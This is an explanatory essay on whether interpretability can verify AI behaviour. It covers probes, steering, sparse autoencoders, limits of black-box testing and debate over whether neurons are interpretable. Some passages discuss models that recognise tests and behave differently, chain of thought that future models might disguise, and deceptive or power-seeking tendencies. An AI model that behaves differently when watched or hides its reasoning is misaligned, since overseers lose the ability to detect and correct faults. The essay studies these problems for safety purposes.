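# Can advanced AI systems be made interpretable enough to verify their behaviour?

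## What would it mean to verify an AI system by looking inside it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers little by little until the outputs are good enough. Developers design this procedure, but not the abilities that result from it. They almost never understand the mechanisms behind those abilities, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field.

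Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Predicting what a system will do on any input would come close to verifying it, but controlling it a bit better may take far less knowledge.

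### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

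Once training ends, a network's weights and biases stay fixed, but its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input, change with every input. This matters for verification because activations recorded on a thousand inputs are evidence about those inputs, while the weights determine what the network does on every possible input.

Training usually works by gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on the training examples, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in their textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the examples specify what the last layer should output but not what the hidden layers should do. The hidden layers therefore end up with whatever arrangement happened to reduce the error.

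Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are networks called transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list, called the residual stream, passes through every layer in turn. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which is a small network of the kind described above, then processes the information at each position. Both add their results to the stream for later layers to use. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

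### A network small enough to read

Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No purely linear formula can compute it; the best linear fit outputs 0.5 every time. *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives a solution with two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

If h1 and h2 are the two hidden activations, then y = h1 − 2·h2. The network computes the following values for the four possible inputs.

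| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows that the network is right, and the weights explain why. Both neurons give x1 and x2 the same weight, so only the sum of the inputs matters. The activation h1 counts how many inputs are 1. The bias of −1 keeps h2 at zero unless both inputs are 1. When they are, h2 is 1, and its output weight of −2 cancels the 2 from h1.

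This explanation also covers inputs that are not in the table. If s is the sum of the two inputs, the output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. So the input (0.5, 0.5) gives 1, and (2, 2) gives −2. Someone who had read the weights could work out the output for any pair of numbers, which running the four cases alone would not reveal.

Training rarely produces a tidy network. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* takes the rule "if x then y, else z" on inputs of 0 and 1, builds a two-neuron network for it by hand with weights of 1 and −1, and then trains a network of the same shape. One of the trained neurons computes ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74), and the other computes ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84). The trained network is within 1% of the right answer on all eight inputs, and with some effort one can work out roughly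 what each neuron does. The first is positive unless x is 0 and z is 1, and the second is large only when x and y are both 1. Another training run can give quite different weights. The chapter calls even this example difficult to explain, and adds that realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone to try. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are, more or less, betting that networks of that size can be explained.

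A large network has billions of weights, too many to read one by one, but their number is only part of the difficulty. Each neuron in the exclusive-or network has one job, while many neurons in large networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated, so there may be no single job to discover. Nobody can list all the possible inputs to a large network, either. A truth table defines correct behaviour for exclusive-or, but no such table exists for "does not deceive its user", so even with a perfect account of the mechanism, people would still have to decide which mechanisms count as faults.

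### Reading, changing and removing

Researchers who work on a network's internals mostly rely on three operations, and the exclusive-or network is big enough to show all of them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, typically by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Here, either the rule "h2 is above 0.5" or the rule "h1 is above 1.5" detects "both inputs are 1" perfectly.

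Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. Setting h2 to zero leaves y = h1, which is right on three inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 on (1, 1), so the network needs h2 only for that input. The ablation also exposes a weakness of probes, because the probe on h1 still detects "both inputs are 1" without error even though the network now gets that case wrong. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it in the way the probe's label suggests, which is why Sharkey and colleagues describe probes as detecting correlations and not causes.

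Steering changes a network's hidden activations to alter its output. For example, adding 0.5 to h2 on the input (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0, as if both inputs had been 1. For language models, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations at a hidden layer over a set of harmful examples and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the resulting steering vector to the residual stream makes harmful answers more likely.

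Steering and ablation give causal evidence that probes cannot, but they can put a network in a state it never reaches in normal operation. In the exclusive-or network, steering produced h1 = 1 together with h2 = 0.5, a combination that no input produces. The network's behaviour in that state is more a clue to the mechanism than an example of normal operation. The same problem can arise in large models, where it is much harder to check for.

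### Three meanings of "verify"

People who say interpretability could verify an AI system may mean that it could find a fault, help estimate how often faults occur, or prove that a fault is absent. These claims need very different evidence.

Suppose the exclusive-or network has to keep its output between 0 and 1. Running the input (2, 2), which gives −2, is enough to find a fault. Estimating how often faults occur requires specifying how the inputs are distributed. The output is negative half the time if both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, but never if both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Proving that there are no faults requires an argument that covers every input in a stated set. For inputs between 0 and 1, the argument is short: their sum lies between 0 and 2, and as it increases over that range, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

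A method for finding faults can be useful even if it is quite unreliable, because developers can check each suspected fault by running the model. But if a method sometimes misses faults, finding none does not prove that the model has none. Much of the evidence that interpretability "works" is about finding faults, and does not show that it can rule them out.

### How far testing goes

One reason to look inside a model is that testing can only put an upper bound on how often it fails. Testing is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. If a model fails with probability p on each query, the chance that n independent tests turn up no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but they can't support a lower bound at that confidence.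 Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool clinical studies, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment has no adverse effect, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which at a million queries a day would mean 3,000 failures daily. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. Even at that rate, Angell and colleagues point out, a model that answers a million queries a day will produce a harmful output about once a day on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), contrast evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions daily.

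Rare failures of this sort are easy to produce. Angell and colleagues gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests without trick wording. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, a grading model judged the answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 10,000 times, the grading model judged at least one answer harmful for 74% of them.

Better statistical methods extend the limit somewhat. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts are within a factor of ten of the true risk. Angell and colleagues' work is more relevant here because it uses the model's internals to improve a black-box estimate. They steer the model so that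 harmful answers become common, sample from the steered version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. This matches brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

It is unclear how far that trick extends. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues sampled a billion responses from a very small language model to obtain genuine examples of its rare behaviours, some with a probability of one in 100,000. They then checked whether methods that need less computing yield similar examples. Samples from prompting and steering stayed far from the real distribution however much computing the researchers added. Fine-tuning on genuine rare examples matched prompting and steering only after about a million runs of the model, and avoiding that much computing was the reason for using such methods. The benchmark measures how realistic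 the samples are, not how accurate the estimated rates are, so it does not refute the estimates of Angell and colleagues. But it suggests caution in drawing conclusions about the original model from a steered one.

These figures hold only for inputs like those tested. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), think that most evaluations fall well short of this assumption because they cover too little, do not represent real use, and are recognisable as tests. Their remedy, which OpenAI has adopted, is to take recent conversations with an older model, delete the last answer from each, and have the new model write its own. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predictions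 made this way were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of one million.

More test data can in principle reveal rare failures, but it doesn't solve the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and almost 100% of material from traditional test sets as evaluation. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not act on it, but Anthropic had reason to worry that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a model does act on it, the 3/n bound applies only to its failure rate under testing. Replayed conversations help, but OpenAI concedes that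 spotting some faults in them depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and that future models might write less of it down or disguise it.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

The best-known argument that interpretability should fill this gap is in Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the fact that nobody programs a generative model's behaviour, and quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

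Amodei argues that this opacity causes several risks that people usually discuss separately. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, so they cannot rule it out. They also cannot settle whether the danger is real, because nobody has caught a model "red-handed" with deceitful or power-seeking thoughts, and the debate rests on theoretical arguments that some find compelling and others laughable. A model's outward behaviour is especially poor evidence of such thoughts. Amodei compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent, because developers discover jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into giving forbidden help) only by stumbling on them. Finally, it discourages people from using AI where a few errors could do great harm, or where the law requires an explanation, as in mortgage decisions.

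He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. He acknowledges that this is far off. Anthropic had found over 30 million features (roughly, concepts that a model represents) in a mid-sized model, but he thinks that even a small one may contain a billion or more, so the share found would be 3% or less. He also grants that developers would need more than a complete list of concepts to know how to make a model safer.

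A scan of this kind looks for faults, and a clean result would be probabilistic evidence that there are none, never proof. The more often the scan misses faults, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose developers put the chance of some fault at one in ten, and the scan catches nine out of ten such faults with no false alarms. A clean scan then lowers the chance to about one in ninety, which would be enough for many engineering purposes. But researchers first have to measure the detection rate, in practice by testing the scan on models in which they have planted faults, and planted faults may be easier to catch than those that arise in ordinary training.

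Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach the MRI stage within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thinks that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and calls it basically unacceptable to remain ignorant of how they work. On these dates, interpretability would probably reach the MRI stage after such systems exist. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and proposes more interpretability researchers, rules that make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing, and export controls on chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two to use for safety work. Anthropic has a nearer and more modest goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", but the problems left undetected could include the ones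 that matter.

The essay makes a persuasive case that opacity makes these risks harder to deal with. Its case that looking inside a model will be more trustworthy than watching its behaviour is weaker, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes that claim. The evidence that behaviour can mislead leaves open whether activations can mislead too.

Three kinds of method support the hope that looking inside a network will prove trustworthy enough to verify its behaviour. Reverse-engineering breaks the network into components, proposes a role for each and tests the proposals, which takes a few minutes for the exclusive-or network. Visualisation and analysis tools let people inspect a model that nobody has fully taken apart. Mathematical limits on what a network can do are the only method aimed directly at proving that a behaviour is absent, and they do not always require anyone to understand the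 network. Reverse-engineering promises the most insight, but it depends on the parts of a network having roles people can name, and the exclusive-or network makes that condition look easy to meet.

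## Do the parts of a network have meanings that people can identify?

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, responds strongly to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, made this neuron famous. The paper's main proposal was that features are the fundamental unit of a network. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In the easiest case, the direction lines up with a single neuron, and one label, such as "curve", describes what that neuron does. The cat-and-car neuron had no such label, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

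A neuron might respond to both cats and cars for either of two reasons. They might share a feature that helps the network recognise images, in which case the neuron has a single meaning that people have failed to identify. Or they might share the neuron only because they rarely appear together, so the network can use it for both and use other neurons to distinguish them. The pairing would then be close to arbitrary. Another training run might have paired cats with teapots, and a list of what each neuron responds to would explain very little. Cammarata says that he helped to propose both explanations, and that he and most of the field favoured the second.

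### Storing three features in two numbers

One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A small example shows that this can work.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which may be negative, and that three features matter: A, B and C. Give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

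A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The network stores a set of features by adding up their directions. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adding the products. The same calculation on the directions of two different features gives −0.5. So if only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the later layer recovers A exactly.

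| Features present | Raw readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The table also shows that two features present at once are each read back at half strength, and that all three together cancel out. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If each feature appears independently on 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each appears on half of them. Scott Alexander gives a more crowded example in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can be read as "apple".

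Looking at the two activations separately is misleading. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, while the second is 0.866 for B and −0.866 for C. Neither has a meaning of its own, although together they represent all three features. A space with many dimensions can represent far more features per dimension, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows far faster than the number of dimensions.

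### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features like this, the natural remedy is to work out the directions and describe the activations in terms of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to do so. Its encoder takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero:

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

Its decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activations:

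x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight. The decoder's directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength.

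The three directions above sum to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal A, but they also equal 2A + B + C, and in general (1 + c)A + cB + cC for any c ≥ 0. All these descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ(1 + 3c), which is smallest when c is 0, so training settles on the description that uses A alone. The penalty also makes the strength of A slightly too low. If A has strength f and the other directions are unused, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.1, the strength is 0.95 instead of 1.

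This loss doesn't reward features for being understandable to people or for being used by the original network. Researchers hoped that sparsity would produce features with both properties, and early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and expanded its 512 neurons into several thousand features. They scored neurons and features by hand on a rubric, and considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

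In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* that the reconstruction error fell steadily as Anthropic used more computing power on the SAEs, and that the features were again easier to interpret than the neurons. One feature was active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) recounts that when the researchers amplified this feature, Claude brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. When they set the feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

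The steering is causal evidence for the label, but only for one feature, in a state far outside the model's normal range. It also does not show that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes everything the feature does. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of representations does not explain a model's computations or by itself make the model safer. A feature for lying, for example, may only mean that the model can represent the idea of a lie.

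### What went wrong with the dictionaries

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and whatever it leaves out belongs to no feature. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much they vary from one token to the next, so up to about a third of the variance could belong to no feature. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how this loss affects a model's predictions. When they replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

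What an SAE leaves out is tolerable when someone is only looking for clues, but it is a serious problem for verification because a fault could lie in the missing part. SAEs are also most likely to leave out rare features. Omitting a feature that appears once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to assign it a direction.

A high share of explained variance is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's real features. *StefanHex's Shortform* compares SAEs with k-means clustering, an old method that sorts activations into groups and describes each activation only by its group's average. Clustering explains 72 to 87% of the variance, against 90% or more for many SAEs. With a standard statistical step added first, it roughly matches ordinary SAEs. On a quick look, the clusters also seem to have single meanings.

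SAEs yield features that people can label even when they are trained on the activations of a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing. The usual summary scores are often too similar to distinguish these SAEs from SAEs trained on the activations of trained networks. This may be because the text itself contains sparse, overlapping patterns that a random network largely preserves. Some features of trained networks clearly do come from learned computation, but finding many features with sensible labels does not prove that they do, because the labels may partly reflect patterns in the text.

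Researchers can test whether features are useful without settling whether they are real. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A plain linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. Probes limited to one SAE feature did not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar kinds. Unfamiliar prompts are the case that matters for safety, because people who misuse a model keep changing how they ask. The team then moved most of its effort away from SAEs.

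Christopher Potts of Stanford also mentions in *Methodological disaster zone* that SAEs did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering with them. Alexander's later survey, *The Story So Far*, adds that different SAEs found different sets of features in the same model, and that features were often less specific than their labels suggested.

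Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that a linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect something that somebody already thought to look for. An SAE needs no labels and might reveal a problem that nobody expected. The DeepMind test provides little evidence about that use. But finding some faults doesn't show that there are no others, and the more an SAE's features vary from one training run to the next, the less we can conclude from not finding a fault.

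### Cammarata's rereading

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that rejects the premise behind all this work. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its best-known evidence and that researchers can study neurons without first untangling them.

He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. He had seen its grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing it might show, and he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The same neuron responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail, and rounded shapes lower its activation. He also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that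 detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

The new examples make this reading more credible. A link between two things is easy to invent after the fact, but a V shape also predicts which other images should and should not activate the neuron. Still, the reading may be incomplete. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. A plain V on a blank background would be a useful test. If it activates the neuron much less than a cat does, "V shape" is only part of the description.

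Cammarata's general explanation is that a neuron starts with one pattern and develops offshoots of it during training, which develop offshoots of their own. He calls this recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last patterns seem an odd pair without the step between them. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Base64 strings (data written as letters and digits) and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought this mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

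The essay comes closest to a controlled comparison when it discusses the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata thinks the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look worse. He finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret when the model has the same size and training data but uses ordinary improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. If a shortage of neurons had forced single neurons to represent unrelated things, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. This counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, provided that other people judge the neurons the same way.

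For language models, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, have one main meaning. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

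Cammarata expects each neuron that people understand to make its neighbours easier to understand, because it limits what they could be doing. He also thinks that larger models learn neurons with narrower meanings, which are easier to recognise. If so, explaining a whole network and then looking up the relevant part might be simpler than searching directly for something as vague as "deception". His most hopeful conclusion, which he calls highly speculative, is that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

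Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it stands to gain if customers believe that networks are legible. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. But Cammarata's essay undercuts some of his own earlier work, as well as the case for SAEs, which Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* had listed among the field's current methods. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to want outside checks on the claim, though it doesn't justify dismissing it.

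### What the percentages measure

Coverage of the essay often compared these figures with an older one of 1.7%, from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Steven Bills, Cammarata, Gao and others at OpenAI. The older figure measures something else, so the comparison gives the misleading impression that the readable share of a language model rose about fiftyfold in three years.

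The researchers used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL automatically. They gave GPT-4 passages of text that strongly activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation. They then gave GPT-4 only that explanation and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance. The test passages included some that strongly activate the neuron, which made high scores easier to get. When the researchers scored explanations only on randomly chosen passages, the share fell to 0.2%.

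A neuron could fail this test without being polysemantic, because GPT-4 might have written a poor explanation from a few examples or predicted activations badly from a good explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) remark in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that explanations of this kind often fit poorly. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 could explain and simulate in 2023, and the share with a clear meaning could have been much higher.

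A neuron could also pass with an incomplete explanation. Suppose its activations on five snippets of text are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, where the 8 is for "diy" and the 4 is for "do it yourself". An explanation that mentions only "diy" might lead to the predictions 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 0.875, well above the threshold, even though the explanation leaves out "do it yourself".

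Cammarata's estimates depend on his judgement, made with the help of modern AI tools, of whether a neuron has one main meaning, allowing for small offshoots. He suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as having a few grouped meanings, on the grounds that the network treats them as similar. The percentages depend on how similar meanings must be to count as a group. Sampling error matters much less, since the usual margin of error for 70% of 500 neurons is about 4 percentage points either way.

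The Qwen3-32B figure also uses a different unit, because Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends of a neuron as separate poles. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two weighted sums. One acts as a gate, which is nearly shut when that sum is negative. The other can have either sign, so the neuron can add its output direction to the residual stream or subtract it. A neuron with one function at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end would count as two clean poles, although most people would call it polysemantic. The negative end hardly matters in GPT-2 XL, because that model's neurons barely go below zero.

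The 1.7% and 90% figures thus come from different models, units and tests. Mowshowitz praises the work in *I Can See Everything* but also says that nobody has shown an increase with those three things held constant. A fair comparison would require writing new descriptions for the GPT-2 XL neurons and scoring them by the 2023 method with the same threshold of 0.7.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) move some way towards such a test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Goodfire published on 10 November with Cammarata as a co-author. AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and the researchers evaluate them in four ways. As these terms are normally used, detection means telling from a description which texts activate the neuron, and simulation means predicting how strongly, much as in 2023. Input synthesis means writing new texts that should activate it. Mode classification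 tests whether a description of a neuron that does more than one thing can be used to sort its activations into the right "mode". Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions in the same space, a comparison that would also have helped the early work on SAEs. They conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

These tests are much better than impressions because a description can fail them. In an imaginary example from Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and the explanation given is that Italy makes all of them. A determined person can find a label for almost any list, but if this one is right, the neuron should also respond to Italian marble and ignore Belgian shotguns.

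### Evidence from other groups

Nine months before Cammarata returned to neurons, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the neurons in MLP layers are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs. A main reason for training SAEs had been to explain behaviour with fewer parts, but this result means that an explanation in terms of neurons need not involve more parts than one in terms of SAE features. Neurons also have an advantage for verification because they are the network's own parts. Explanations that use them don't depend on a reconstruction of the model, so whatever remains unexplained consists of neurons that people can count and return to.

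Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics, hacking and scripture. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

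A neuron's output direction is fixed, apart from its sign and size. If that direction mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This work is the best support so far for the milder part of Cammarata's thesis, since it comes from another organisation and uses a different method. It does not confirm his 90%, because rarely adding two unrelated concepts at once is not the same as having one main job.

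Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least for well-trained models that use most of their capacity. Compression is far more necessary in the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL it is a list of 1,600 numbers, and all 307,200 neurons add their results to it, so at most 1,600 of their output directions can be perpendicular to one another. Linsefors also argues that if features overlapped everywhere, the interference would overwhelm the computation, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. As further evidence, she cites a Goodfire method for splitting up a network's parameters, which finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

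If she is right, the two sides have partly been describing different parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on neurons, where Cammarata now says an SAE was unnecessary. Anthropic trained its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, where features may really be crowded together. Clean neurons would then make it easier to see what each MLP layer contributes, but the residual stream, which carries everything between layers, could still be as hard to read as the example with three features in two numbers.

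### Main meanings and complete ones

Interpretability specialists were less enthusiastic about the essay than other people at AI companies. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might be a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw interpretability researchers, including Gao, call it merely "fine".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about words, since whether "iy" and "do it yourself" make one meaning or two depends on what the label is for. For a scientist who wants to know why the neuron exists, an account of how it developed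 is a real explanation.

For verification, a neuron's rare secondary meanings matter more than its main label. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" is accurate and would let somebody predict most of what the neuron does. But suppose the rare mode accounts for one activation in a thousand. A reviewer who looks at 100 random activations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If it is also weaker than the main mode, it won't appear in a list of the strongest activations, even a long one. Testing a system's behaviour can miss rare failures for the same reason. The choice of text also matters, since earlier researchers found that explanations of neurons vary with the dataset they come from.

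Even a small unexplained share also amounts to many poles. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP layers, and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4% remain unexplained, that is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, which could easily include some that produce a behaviour nobody has noticed.

Nanda also objects that neurons could mean something together that their individual labels don't show, even if every label were complete and correct. In his deliberately silly example, as the Hindustan Times relates it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling more neurons would not easily solve this problem, because people would also have to check combinations. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a real plan would presumably involve more than two neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results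 also suggest that neurons work in combination. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person could still follow what was going on.

Labelling a network's neurons is not enough to establish what the network does, because its behaviour also depends on the weights that combine them. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden neuron h1 counts how many inputs are 1, and h2 detects whether both are. The output is h1 − 2·h2. Changing the −2 to −1 leaves the meanings of both neurons the same, but the network then computes ordinary "or", which is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

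Cammarata doesn't claim that labels are enough, and he wants researchers to study the connections between neurons as well. He describes neurons as control flow, which matters because of what it lets through and what it blocks. He sees "deception" as only a starting point, and thinks the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that people will discover by looking. He compares explanations to jigsaw pieces that constrain one another, which should rule out most of the possible combinations. Other groups can test this by checking whether someone who knows the labels in one layer and the weights leading out of it can predict what a neuron in the next layer responds to before looking at any examples.

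## Can the steps of a model's computation be traced?

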